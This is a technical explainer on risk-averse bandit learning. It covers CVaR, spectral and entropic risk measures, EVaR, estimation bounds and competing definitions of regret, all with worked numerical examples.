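The first inequality holds because Q gives each outcome at most 1/τ times its nominal probability, and the second because the shortfall (b − X)⁺ is never less than b − X. So every b gives a lower bound on the expected value of X that the adversary can achieve. Setting b to the quantile gives the highest of these bounds, and the adversary can attain it.

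Coherence now follows quickly. In terms of losses, ρ(L) = −CVaR_τ(−L) is the largest expected loss over a fixed set of distributions, and any measure of that form satisfies the four axioms. Acerbi and Tasche prove subadditivity more directly, without assuming finitely many outcomes. Take two rewards X and Y, and look at the worst fraction τ of outcomes for their total. The average of X over those outcomes can't be lower than the CVaR of X, which is its average over its own worst outcomes. The same is true of Y. Adding the two gives

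CVaR_τ(X + Y) ≥ CVaR_τ(X) + CVaR_τ(Y),

which is subadditivity with the sign flipped for rewards.

Georg Pflug used the optimisation formula to prove that conditional value at risk is coherent. At about the same time, Acerbi and Tasche proved it from the average of quantiles. Rockafellar writes that before these results, nobody had identified a coherent measure of much practical use.

### What CVaR ignores

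The adversary gives no probability to outcomes above the quantile, so improving them leaves CVaR unchanged. Suppose half of R's successes paid 10 instead of 1. The mean of R would rise from 0.9 to 4.95, but its worst fifth would still be half failures and half successes that pay 1. Its CVaR at τ = 0.2 would therefore stay at 0.5, and the learner would still choose S. This is consistent with monotonicity, which allows ties.

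Acerbi points out that an investor may want to distinguish between portfolios that differ only in their better outcomes. One way to do this is to average CVaRs at several levels. For example, half the CVaR at τ = 0.2 plus half the mean gives the original R a value of 0.7 and the improved R about 2.7. A weight of 2.5% on the mean is enough for the improved R to beat S.

Such averages are called spectral risk measures, and each can also be written as a weighted average of quantiles, with weight φ(u) on the quantile at level u. CVaR at level τ has a weight of 1/τ below τ and zero above it. The half-and-half measure has a weight of 3 below 0.2 and 0.5 above it. Acerbi proves that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when the weights are non-negative, total 1, and never increase with u, so that worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. VaR fails this test because it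 puts all its weight at one level and none on the worse outcomes below it.

Weights that increase toward better outcomes penalize diversification. Suppose two positions do badly at different times. Compared with adding their separate quantiles, holding both raises the worse outcomes of the total and lowers the better ones by the same amount. Because the better outcomes carry more weight, the pair scores lower than the sum of the two positions' scores, even though diversification has made it safer.

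### Kusuoka's theorem

A risk measure is law invariant if it assigns the same risk to any two losses with the same distribution. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proves that, under a continuity condition, every law-invariant coherent measure is the worst case over some set of weighted averages of CVaRs. Spectral measures are the special case in which the set contains a single average. Kusuoka also proves that they are the only measures in this class that are additive for losses that rise and fall together.

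Suppose the set contains two rules, CVaR at τ = 0.2 and an equal mix of the mean and the worst case. For R, the first gives 0.5 and the second 0.45, so R is worth the lower value, 0.45. An arm that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise gets 0 from the first rule and 0.35 from the second, so it is worth 0. Different sets can produce the same measure, but *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2012) shows that there is always a unique smallest closed set.

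The theorem assumes that any event can be divided into pieces of any smaller probability, and it can fail without this assumption. Suppose the only possible outcomes are that R succeeds, with probability 0.9, or fails, with probability 0.1, and that a risk measure equals the loss when R succeeds. This measure is coherent, and it is trivially law invariant because no two different losses have the same distribution. But it assigns zero risk to a loss of 1 that occurs only when R fails, whereas any average of CVaRs assigns that loss a risk of at least its mean, 0.1.

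Kusuoka also proves that any law-invariant coherent measure that is at least as large as VaR at level τ for every loss is also at least as large as CVaR at that level. For example, a loss of 1 that occurs with probability slightly above τ has a VaR of 1, so the measure must also give it a risk of 1. A CVaR at a much higher level would be below 1 because it would include some outcomes with no loss, so the measure's set must contain an average of CVaRs at levels only up to about τ. Such an average is at least as large as CVaR at τ. A bank supervisor who wants to replace VaR with a coherent measure that never requires less capital therefore can't find one less demanding than CVaR, unless the measure depends on something besides the loss distribution.

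### Estimating CVaR from samples

The CVaR estimate from n samples is the average of the lowest τn rewards. If τn isn't a whole number, the last of these rewards gets a fractional weight. With 12 samples and τ = 0.2, the estimate is the sum of the two lowest rewards and 0.4 times the third lowest, divided by 2.4.

Acerbi and Tasche show that the average of the worst samples converges to the true CVaR even when the sample quantile doesn't converge. For R at τ = 0.1, the sample quantile is 0 if at least a tenth of the pulls have failed and 1 otherwise, so it keeps switching forever, while the CVaR estimate converges to 0.

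The estimate uses the size of only the lowest τn rewards and, for the others, only the fact that they were higher. This makes it much noisier than an estimate of the mean. For R at τ = 0.2, its standard deviation is about 1.5/√n, compared with 0.3/√n for the sample mean, so it needs 25 times as many pulls for the same precision. After 100 pulls, there is a 21% chance that R has failed fewer than eight times and so appears better than S. After 1,000 pulls, the chance of this mistake is between 1% and 2%.

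*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) proves that, for a learner choosing from a finite set of options with bounded losses, n samples have an effective sample size of τn, and no method can improve on the resulting error by more than a constant factor. The proof embeds an ordinary learning problem in the tail, so that only about τn of the n samples help identify the best option.

For any reward between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most

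√(3 log(2/δ)/(τn)) + 15 log(2/δ)/(τn),

provided that n is at least 25 log(2/δ). An earlier bound by Brown (2007) requires continuous rewards, which rules out arms like R. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.2, the newer bound is about 0.102 after 10,000 pulls, still slightly more than the gap of 0.1 between R and S. The actual standard deviation at that point is 0.015, so the guarantee is very cautious.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, use another method to get a lower bound on CVaR that is always tighter than Brown's. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that the method shifts the whole observed distribution by as much as sampling error could plausibly have distorted it. For a pessimistic estimate, this means moving a little probability from the best rewards to the lowest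 possible one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2n))/τ, or about 0.07 in the same example. In that example it is smaller than the bound of Wang and colleagues, but it grows as 1/τ instead of 1/√τ, so with plenty of data their bound is tighter once τ is below about 1/6.

Estimates can be more accurate still when even the bad outcomes are mild. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound whose main term depends on the CVaR of the loss instead of the full range of possible losses.

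All these guarantees need a known limit on how bad a reward can be. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) studies losses with no such limit, assuming only that the loss raised to the power 1 + λ has a finite average. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error then shrinks as n^(−λ/(1+λ)), which is 1/√n when λ = 1. Halving the error takes four times as much data when λ = 1 and eight times as much when λ = 0.5.

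## What is log-exponential risk, and is it coherent?

CVaR averages the worst outcomes and ignores the rest. Log-exponential risk counts every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight. For a loss L and a parameter β > 0, it is

ρ(L) = (1/β) log E[exp(βL)],

and the corresponding risk-adjusted value of a reward X is

V_β(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)].

A larger β means more aversion to risk. For arm R with β = 3, failure contributes 0.1 × 1 to the expectation and success contributes 0.9 × e⁻³, or about 0.045. The total is about 0.145, and taking the logarithm and dividing by −3 gives a value of about 0.644. Arm S has a value of 0.6, because the value of a certain reward is the reward itself, whatever β is. The learner therefore chooses R. The arms have equal value when β is about 3.4, and the learner chooses S when β is larger.

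Laeven and Stadje (2011), in *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk*, call log-exponential risk the entropic risk measure and note that insurers know it as the exponential premium. They and Rockafellar use 1/β as the parameter, so a larger parameter means less caution. Some papers on learning reverse the sign of β.

### The certainty equivalent of exponential utility

Log-exponential risk comes from expected utility. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) starts from the utility function u(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β and defines c as the certain amount that is as good as the random reward X. Setting u(c) = E[u(X)] gives exp(−βc) = E[exp(−βX)], so c = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], which is V_β(X). Economists call c the certainty equivalent of X.

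Other utility functions also have certainty equivalents, but these generally violate translation invariance. With a square-root utility, R has a certainty equivalent of 0.9² = 0.81. If every reward rises by 1, the certainty equivalent rises to 1.885, an increase of 1.075. The increase is more than 1 because the extra wealth makes the person less worried about the gamble. With exponential utility, the increase is exactly 1. When the probabilities are known, only linear and exponential utilities have this property, a result that Laeven and Stadje trace to older work.

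For small β, the measure is close to a simple formula in the mean μ and variance σ² of the reward. Expanding the exponential to second order gives

E[exp(−βX)] ≈ 1 − βμ + (β²/2)(μ² + σ²).

To take the logarithm, use log(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2. The second term contributes −β²μ²/2, which cancels the μ² in the expansion. Dividing by −β leaves

V_β(X) ≈ μ − (β/2)σ².

The formula is exact for normally distributed rewards. For R at β = 0.1, it gives 0.8955, and the true value is 0.8954. At β = 3 it gives 0.765 instead of 0.644, mainly because it ignores the skewness of an arm whose reward is usually 1 and occasionally 0.

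The approximation can also violate monotonicity, which the exact measure always satisfies. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 has an exact value of 0.033 at β = 3. The approximation gives 0.1 − 0.135 = −0.035, so the learner would refuse the ticket.

V_β(X) approaches the mean of X as β shrinks towards 0, and the worst outcome as β grows. If the worst outcome, m, has probability p, then E[exp(−βX)] is at least p × exp(−βm), so V_β(X) is at most m + log(1/p)/β. For R, this upper bound is 2.3/β, or 0.23 at β = 10.

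### A price for pessimism

Like other convex measures, log-exponential risk is a worst case over alternative distributions, each with its own penalty. The penalty here uses relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a distribution Q is from the nominal distribution P:

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)],

where Q/P is the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P give to an outcome. It is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q gives any weight to an outcome that P rules out. The dual formula is

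V_β(X) = min over Q of E_Q[X] + D(Q‖P)/β.

To prove it, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−βX) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since log(Q*/P) = −βX + βV_β(X), every Q satisfies

E_Q[X] + D(Q‖P)/β = V_β(X) + D(Q‖Q*)/β.

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore V_β(X), and Q* attains it.

For R at β = 3, Q* raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.69. The expected reward falls to 0.309 and the penalty adds 0.335, for a total of 0.644. The adversary behind CVaR at τ = 0.2 can multiply any probability by up to five without penalty, but no further. Under log-exponential risk, he can multiply it by 6.9 or more, but every departure from P adds a penalty.

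Laeven and Stadje suggest that such a penalty suits someone who regards P as an approximation and finds other distributions less plausible the further they are from P. On this reading, β measures how much that person distrusts P.

### What happens when the stakes change

In the loss form, log-exponential risk satisfies three of the standard axioms for risk measures. It is monotone because a larger loss has a larger exponential. It is translation invariant because adding c to the loss multiplies E[exp(βL)] by exp(βc), and taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns that factor into an added c. It is convex because the dual formula expresses it as a maximum of functions that are each linear in L plus a constant.

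Positive homogeneity fails. For any positive multiple λ,

V_β(λX) = λ × V_{λβ}(X),

so doubling the stakes has the same effect on the choice between arms as doubling β. With β = 3 and all rewards doubled, R is worth 0.76 and S is worth 1.2. The learner who preferred R now prefers S by a wide margin. In fact, raising the stakes by about 13% is enough to change her choice, because that takes λβ past 3.4.

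In the dual formula, a larger stake increases the adversary's gain from pessimism but leaves the penalty for it unchanged. When the stakes double, the adversary raises the chance of failure to 0.98. The value of R can never exceed log(10)/3, or about 0.77, however large its reward for success, because R always has a 0.1 chance of yielding nothing.

Subadditivity also fails, because two claims on the same play of R are worth 0.76 together and 1.29 if valued separately. Log-exponential risk is therefore convex but not coherent, except in its two limits, the mean and the worst case.

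Two independent plays are another matter. If X and Y are independent, the expectation of exp(−β(X + Y)) is the product of the separate expectations, and so

V_β(X + Y) = V_β(X) + V_β(Y).

Ten independent plays of R are worth 6.44 at β = 3, compared with 6 for ten plays of S. A learner who prefers R for one play therefore prefers it for any number of independent plays. In contrast, a learner who uses the 0.05-quantile prefers S when judging each of a hundred plays separately, but R when judging their total.

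Additivity also makes precise Samuelson's advice to split the stakes over many tosses, which he gave to a colleague who refused a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. If the colleague has an exponential utility with β = 0.005 per dollar, one toss is worth −$1.65 to him, so repeating it a hundred times is worth −$165. But a hundred tosses to win $2 or lose $1, the bet Samuelson recommended, are worth about $49.

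Another drawback of the exponential weight is that it can make the risk infinite when losses have no upper limit. If the logarithm of a loss L has a standard normal distribution, the mean loss is 1.65 and the average of the worst 5% is about 8.6. The log-exponential risk is nevertheless infinite for every β, because exp(βL) grows faster than the probability of large losses shrinks. An exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 has finite risk when β is below 1 and infinite risk otherwise. This problem can't arise in bandits whose rewards lie between 0 and 1.

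### How the measure came to be called coherent

The label goes back to Rockafellar's 2007 tutorial, where he introduces log-exponential risk as his first example without positive homogeneity and says that it is therefore coherent only in the extended sense. In his 2010 lecture slides, *Risk Versus Deviation, Regret and Entropic Duality*, he lists log E[exp(X)] as "coherent and averse", and only the heading of the previous slide shows that he means extended coherence.

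Bandit papers then dropped the qualifier. The abstract of *Robust Risk-Averse Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Maillard, 2013) describes the goal as finding the arm "maximizing some coherent risk measure criterion". *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee, 2014) identifies Maillard's measure as log-exponential risk and, citing Rockafellar's tutorial, says that it "belongs to the class of so-called coherent risk measures". That is correct in Rockafellar's extended sense, but readers who know the word from Artzner and colleagues will take it to mean that the measure scales in proportion to the stakes.

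Laeven and Stadje's term "entropy coherent" is another source of confusion. A measure is entropy coherent if it is the worst log-exponential risk over a set of nominal distributions. The set may contain a single distribution, so ordinary log-exponential risk is entropy coherent even though it is not coherent. More recent work on learning tends to be clearer. Bahrami and colleagues, for example, state that the entropic measure, unlike CVaR, is not coherent.

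The mistake matters most when someone rescales rewards. Bandit papers often assume rewards between 0 and 1, as Zimin and colleagues do, so a user whose rewards run from 0 to 2 will naturally halve them first. This is harmless under a coherent measure, but under log-exponential risk she must also double β. If she leaves it at 3, the algorithm will look for R even though she prefers S at the original stakes. Because β is measured per unit of reward, a value copied from another application means little without the reward units used there.

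Zimin and colleagues also give an approximation in terms of the mean and variance. For a loss with mean μ and variance σ², and with λ in place of β, their formula is

μ + (λ/2)μ² + (λ/2)σ².

This is the result of expanding E[exp(λL)], subtracting 1 and dividing by λ, without taking the logarithm. Taking the logarithm cancels the μ² term, as before, and the approximation becomes μ + (λ/2)σ².

The extra term can change which arm the formula favours. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the reward, so that S always loses 0.4 and R loses 1 with probability 0.1. At λ = 10, the published formula gives 1.2 for S and 0.6 for R, so it favours R. The corrected formula gives 0.4 for S and 0.55 for R, and the exact measure gives 0.4 and 0.77, so both favour S. In this example the published formula favours R at every level of risk aversion λ. The error doesn't invalidate the paper's theorem, which covers any continuous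 function of the mean and variance, but an algorithm that uses the published formula optimises something other than log-exponential risk.

### Entropic value at risk

There is a way to keep the exponential weighting and recover positive homogeneity. Ahmadi-Javid introduced entropic value at risk (EVaR) in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012), starting from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on the probability of extreme outcomes. For rewards, the inequality is

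P(X ≤ x) ≤ exp(βx) × E[exp(−βX)] for every β > 0.

It holds because exp(β(x − X)) is at least 1 whenever X ≤ x and is positive otherwise. Choosing x so that the right-hand side equals τ gives

x = V_β(X) − log(1/τ)/β.

The chance of a reward this low or lower is at most τ, so x is a lower bound on the τ-quantile. Each β gives a different bound, and EVaR is the best of them:

EVaR_τ(X) = max over β > 0 of V_β(X) − log(1/τ)/β.

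For R at τ = 0.2, the best β is about 4.05. The log-exponential value is then 0.532, the second term takes away 0.397, and EVaR is 0.135. When all rewards double, the best β halves and EVaR doubles to 0.27. Log-exponential risk fails to scale because β stays fixed while the stakes change, and EVaR avoids this by choosing β afresh for each reward. (The maximum can also lie at infinity. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, show that this happens when the worst outcome has a probability of at least τ, and EVaR then equals that outcome.)

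The dual formula for EVaR has a limit on relative entropy where log-exponential risk has a price:

EVaR_τ(X) = min of E_Q[X] over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/τ).

The argument uses the dual of log-exponential risk. For any permitted Q and any β,

V_β(X) − log(1/τ)/β ≤ E_Q[X] + (D(Q‖P) − log(1/τ))/β ≤ E_Q[X],

so no choice of β can give more than the minimum. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to β is (log(1/τ) − D(Q*‖P))/β². At the best β it is zero, which means that Q* has a relative entropy of exactly log(1/τ). Both inequalities then become equalities for Q = Q*. For R at τ = 0.2, the limit is log 5, and the adversary can raise the chance of failure to 0.865.

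EVaR satisfies all four axioms because it is a worst case over a fixed set of distributions. The dual formula also shows that EVaR never exceeds CVaR at the same τ. CVaR is the worst case over distributions Q that give no outcome more than 1/τ times its nominal probability. For any such Q, log(Q/P) is at most log(1/τ) in every outcome, so its average under Q, D(Q‖P), is also at most log(1/τ). EVaR's set therefore contains every distribution in CVaR's set, as well as others, so the lowest expected reward over EVaR's set is no higher.

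The gap between the two measures can be large, as the values of R show:

| τ | CVaR of R | EVaR of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A learner using CVaR switches from S to R at τ = 0.25, whereas one using EVaR switches at about τ = 0.73. Replacing CVaR with EVaR while keeping the same τ therefore makes the learner much more cautious. The gap is smaller for a normal distribution. At τ = 0.05, VaR lies 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, CVaR 2.06 and EVaR 2.45.

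Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler explain that EVaR generally depends on the whole distribution, while CVaR depends only on the tail. If half of R's successes yielded 10 instead of 1, its CVaR at τ = 0.2 would stay at 0.5, but its EVaR would rise from 0.135 to 0.164. The mean would rise much more, from 0.9 to 4.95, so in practice EVaR still depends mostly on the failures.

EVaR also requires the loss to have a finite exponential average for at least one β. An exponentially distributed loss meets this condition for any β below 1, but a log-normal loss does not meet it. Explicit formulas for EVaR are uncommon. According to *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024), only the normal distribution had one until that article added formulas for several others, including the Poisson, gamma and exponential distributions.

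EVaR is usually easy to compute by searching numerically over β, especially for a sum of independent rewards. The total of a hundred different independent bets, each with two outcomes, may have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and calculating CVaR exactly requires the lower tail of that distribution. For EVaR, one can calculate V_β separately for each bet, add the results and search over β. Ahmadi-Javid's original paper shows that a broad class of optimisation problems is intractable with CVaR but efficiently solvable with EVaR.

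Coherence also changes how a measure treats a pool of independent risks, which Knispel and Föllmer (2011), in *Entropic Risk Measures*, study for a coherent version of the entropic measure. Under log-exponential risk with a fixed β, pooling makes no difference to the value per play, and R is worth 0.644 each time whether the learner plays once or a thousand times. For EVaR, dividing the value of n independent plays by n gives

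max over β > 0 of V_β(X) − log(1/τ)/(nβ).

The deduction per play shrinks as n grows, so smaller values of β become best and EVaR per play approaches the mean. At τ = 0.2, R's EVaR per play rises from 0.135 for one play to 0.69 for ten and 0.84 for a hundred. A learner who applies EVaR to her total reward therefore prefers S for five or fewer plays and R for six or more.

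## How is regret defined when the goal is a risk measure?

One can calculate ordinary regret by adding up the gaps in mean reward between the best arm and the arms the learner pulled, or by comparing the learner's expected total reward with the best arm's. The two calculations agree because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Most risk measures lack this property, so the two calculations become different definitions of regret. Researchers have also defined regret for policies that run over many steps, and some have applied a risk measure to regret itself.

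| Definition | What the risk measure evaluates |
|---|---|
| Risk regret | The reward distribution of each arm |
| Sequence regret | All the rewards collected in one run |
| Episodic regret | The total reward of one episode |
| Risk of regret | The learner's regret |

### Risk regret and sequence regret

Let V(a) be the risk-adjusted value of arm a, and V* the highest value among the arms. If the learner pulls arm aₜ in round t, its risk regret after n rounds is

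(V* − V(a₁)) + … + (V* − V(aₙ)).

*Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* defines regret this way, with losses in place of rewards, and most work on CVaR bandits does the same. At τ = 0.2, arm S has a CVaR of 0.6 and arm R a CVaR of 0.5, so each pull of R adds 0.1 to the regret and a pull of S adds nothing. This regret has the same structure as ordinary regret, and a UCB learner can again keep it to order log n when one arm is clearly best.

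Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, instead apply the risk measure to the rewards that the learner actually collects. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, extend the idea to many measures. Treat the n rewards from one run as a distribution that gives each of them a weight of 1/n, and let V(run) be its risk-adjusted value. Sequence regret is then

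E[V(run of the best policy)] − E[V(run of the learner)].

Sani and colleagues use the best single arm as the benchmark, while Cassel and colleagues allow any policy that knows the arms' distributions. The resulting regret is per round, so one must multiply it by n to compare it with risk regret.

### What it costs to switch between equally good arms

The two definitions can disagree even when every arm is equally good. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 0.3 or 0.7 with probability 1/4 each and 1 with probability 1/2. At τ = 0.5, the CVaR of B is the average of 0.3 and 0.7, so both arms have a CVaR of 0.5. A learner that alternates between them has no risk regret. In the long run, however, one-eighth of its rewards are 0.3, half are 0.5, one-eighth are 0.7 and a quarter are 1. The worst half consists of all the 0.3s and three-quarters of the 0.5s, which gives a CVaR of

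(1/8 × 0.3 + 3/8 × 0.5) / (1/2) = 0.45.

The learner therefore has a sequence regret of 0.05 per round, however long it plays.

The loss of 0.05 follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which writes CVaR as the maximum of b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ over all targets b. The best target for A is 0.5, and for B it is anything from 0.7 to 1. In the mixed sequence, both arms must share one target. At b = 0.5, A contributes 0.5 but B contributes only 0.4, and no other target gives a higher average.

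Alternating between A and B is different from diversifying. If the learner could split its stake equally between them in each round, it would receive 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75, and its CVaR would still be 0.5. Coherence guarantees that splitting a stake between two equally risky options doesn't increase risk, but it doesn't guarantee the same for alternating between them.

*Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* rejects sequence regret because it could penalise a learner for switching between optimal arms. Whether that is a fault depends on whose risk matters. Suppose A and B are treatments and each round is a patient. If a hospital alternates between them for 1,000 patients, the 500 with the worst outcomes average about 0.45, compared with about 0.5 if everyone received the same treatment. Alternating is therefore worse for a hospital that cares about its worst-off patients.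 But each individual patient still received a treatment with a CVaR of 0.5, the best available.

The objection doesn't apply to log-exponential risk. If a learner pulls arm 1 in a fraction w of rounds and arm 2 in the rest, the average of exp(−βX) over the whole sequence is, in the long run,

w E[exp(−βX₁)] + (1 − w) E[exp(−βX₂)].

Two arms with the same log-exponential value have the same exponential average, so every mixture of them has that average too. For example, when β is about 3.4, S and R are both worth 0.6, and so is any sequence of the two.

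When the learner mixes unequal arms, sequence regret can be much larger than risk regret. At β = 10, S is worth 0.6 and R about 0.23. If the learner pulls R in a tenth of the rounds, its risk regret is 0.037 per round, but the whole sequence is worth 0.44, so its sequence regret is 0.16. The few failures of R dominate the exponential average. Cassel and colleagues warn in a later version of their paper, *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, that adding up the gaps between arms "may underestimate the regret". They also show that, for a wide class of measures and any given set of arms with a single best one, this sum is too low by at most a constant factor. The factor can grow without limit as the arms' values get closer together, which is why most of the difficulty with sequence regret comes from arms that are nearly tied.

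### The best policy for a whole sequence

Under ordinary regret and risk regret, a player who knows the arms pulls the best one every time. Cassel and colleagues show that this is also the best long-run policy under sequence regret if the measure is continuous and no mixture of the arms' distributions is worth more than its best component. Over many rounds, the collected rewards come to resemble such a mixture, weighted by how often the player pulled each arm. Because the measure is continuous, the long-run value of any policy is the value of some mixture, which by the second condition is no higher than the value of the best arm. CVaR, log-exponential risk and mean-variance all meet the second condition. The later version of the paper mentions some measures that don't, including certain ways of reweighting quantiles.

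Over a short horizon, the best policy may switch arms. Suppose there are two rounds and τ = 0.5, so that the player's score is the lower of her two rewards. She can pull S for a sure 0.6, or an arm Q that pays 1 with probability 0.8, 0.6 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.1. She should start with Q. If it pays 1, she should pull it again, since its mean of 0.86 is higher than 0.6. If it pays 0.6, she can't score more than that, so she should pull S to secure it. This policy scores 0.748 on average, compared with 0.742 for always pulling Q and 0.6 for always pulling S.

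Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, make the same point about mean-variance, which is the variance minus a constant c times the mean, so lower is better. Their example has two rounds, c = 1, and two arms with normal rewards, one with mean 0 and variance 1 and the other with mean 1 and variance 2.1. An adaptive policy totals less than 0.7, against 1 for always playing the arm with mean 0. They overlook that always playing the other arm totals only 0.1, because the variance within a pair of rewards is on average half the true variance. Their conclusion still holds, because a player who starts with the arm of mean 1 and switches if its first reward is below 0.05 totals about −0.12.

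Such gains fade as the horizon grows, so a learner can aim for the best single arm. Cassel and colleagues give a UCB algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to each arm's estimated risk-adjusted value. For CVaR, if one arm is strictly best and rewards have a positive density around the τ-quantile, the algorithm's sequence regret per round shrinks roughly as log(n)/n. S and R don't meet the density condition, so only the general guarantee of about √(log(n)/n) applies to them.

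### Exploration risk

Sani and colleagues show what happens when arms are close to tied. Suppose a learner pulls two arms in fractions w and 1 − w of the rounds, and their means differ by Γ. In the long run, the variance of the rewards it collects is

w × (variance of arm 1) + (1 − w) × (variance of arm 2) + w(1 − w)Γ².

Sani and colleagues call the last term exploration risk. It comes from moving between arms with different means, and it would exist even if neither arm were random.

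Suppose two arms pay different fixed amounts and c = 0, so that only variance matters. Pulling either arm alone produces a sequence with no variance. An adaptation of UCB to this objective finds no difference in variance between the arms, so it pulls them equally often. Its regret is then Γ²/4 per round however long it plays, where Γ is the difference between the two payments. In ordinary bandits, the worst-case regret of UCB per round shrinks roughly as 1/√n over n rounds.

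Sani and colleagues address this with a second algorithm that stops exploring at a fixed time. With K arms, it samples all of them equally for K(n/14)^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the one that looks best. Their bound on its expected regret, slightly simplified, is 2K/n^(1/3) per round, or 2Kn^(2/3) in total. The algorithm does worse than the UCB version on easy problems with clear gaps between the arms. Vakili and Zhao prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than n^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas √n is possible for ordinary regret.

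Regret can grow faster under a mean-variance objective than in an ordinary bandit because exploration adds more to it. Suppose the mean-variances of two arms differ by a small amount Δ, while their means differ by 1. A learner needs about 1/Δ² pulls to tell the arms apart, and each pull of the wrong arm adds a roughly constant amount of regret regardless of Δ, so exploration adds about 1/Δ² in total. If the learner doesn't explore enough, it may lose Δ in each of n rounds, or nΔ in total. Both totals are about n^(2/3) when Δ = n^(−1/3). In an ordinary bandit, an exploratory pull adds only Δ, so exploration adds about 1/Δ in total, and this matches nΔ when both are about √n.

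Regret is much lower for a fixed set of arms with a clear gap. Vakili and Zhao prove that the UCB version then has total regret of order log n, as in ordinary bandits.

### Variance within a run and across runs

A low variance within each run doesn't mean that different runs turn out alike. Sani and colleagues illustrate this with one arm that always gives a reward of 0 and another that always gives 1. One learner alternates between them in a fixed order, so its rewards vary within a run but every run is the same. Another picks an arm at random at the start and stays with it, so its rewards have no variance within a run, even though one run may give all 0s and the next all 1s.

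| Variance of | Alternating in a fixed order | Random arm, then no switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards within a run | 1/4 | 0 |
| The reward in a given round, across runs | 0 | 1/4 |
| The total reward, across runs | 0 | n²/4 |

Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, match these three variances to different uses. An investor who dislikes fluctuations cares about the variance within a run. In a clinical trial, the variance in a given round matters because it represents the risk to each patient. Someone saving for retirement cares about the variance of the total.

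They then study the variance in a given round. For two arms whose means differ by Γ, they show that regret is the mean-variance gap times the expected number of wrong choices, plus

p₁(1 − p₁)Γ² + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)Γ²,

where pₜ is the probability that the learner picks the wrong arm in round t. The extra sum is the variance in the learner's own decisions. It is largest when half of all runs choose each arm, and zero when every run makes the same choice.

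Vakili and colleagues conclude that every learner has a worst-case regret of at least n/(4e), or about 0.09n, even if it sees the rewards of all arms in every round. Their hard case has two arms with very different means whose mean-variances differ by only about 1/√n. Data from n rounds aren't enough to tell reliably which arm is better, so a learner that follows the data will favour different arms in different runs. This linear regret would be much larger than the order n^(2/3) regret for the variance within a run.

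The argument does apply to many natural algorithms. For example, if two arms tie and a learner explores for a while before committing to one, it commits to each arm in about half of its runs, and its regret grows linearly. Vakili and colleagues report linear worst-case regret for both of the bandit algorithms they analyse.

However, the bound does not appear to hold for every learner. A learner that always plays the first arm has no decision variance, and its regret in the two problems used for the proof is at most about 0.23√n when c = 0. The proof modifies the learner's policy so that the probability of choosing the worse arm never exceeds one half. This modification depends on which arm is better, but the next step treats the modified policy as a single policy applied to both problems.

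A learner can also avoid linear regret in every problem with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1. It first alternates between the arms in a fixed order for n^(4/5) rounds, which lets it estimate the mean-variance gap to within about n^(−2/5). In each later round it compares the estimate with a threshold, which moves on a fixed schedule between −n^(−1/5) and n^(−1/5). Its choice varies between runs only when the threshold is close to the true gap, which happens in a fraction of about n^(−1/5) of the rounds. The moving threshold sometimes makes it choose the worse arm, but this is rare unless the gap is about n^(−1/5) or smaller. The exploration, the decision variance and the wrong choices each add at most about n^(4/5) to the regret. Like the learner that alternates between 0 and 1, it keeps the variance across runs low by switching in a nearly fixed pattern.

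### Regret over episodes

In an episodic Markov decision process, the learner chooses a policy for each episode of H steps. Let Z(π) be the total reward of one episode under policy π. If the learner uses policy πₖ in episode k, its episodic regret after K episodes is

(V* − V(Z(π₁))) + … + (V* − V(Z(π_K))),

where V* is now the highest value of V(Z(π)) over all policies. Wang and colleagues use this definition with CVaR. It is risk regret with policies in place of arms.

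The length of an episode can change which choice counts as a mistake. At τ = 0.2, S has a higher CVaR than R for a single pull. But if an episode consists of ten pulls and only the total matters, ten pulls of S have a CVaR of 6 and ten pulls of R have a CVaR of 7.58. A learner that always plays S then has a regret of at least 1.58 per episode. (Achievable rates for episodic regret also depend on the number of states and actions.)

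### The risk of the regret itself

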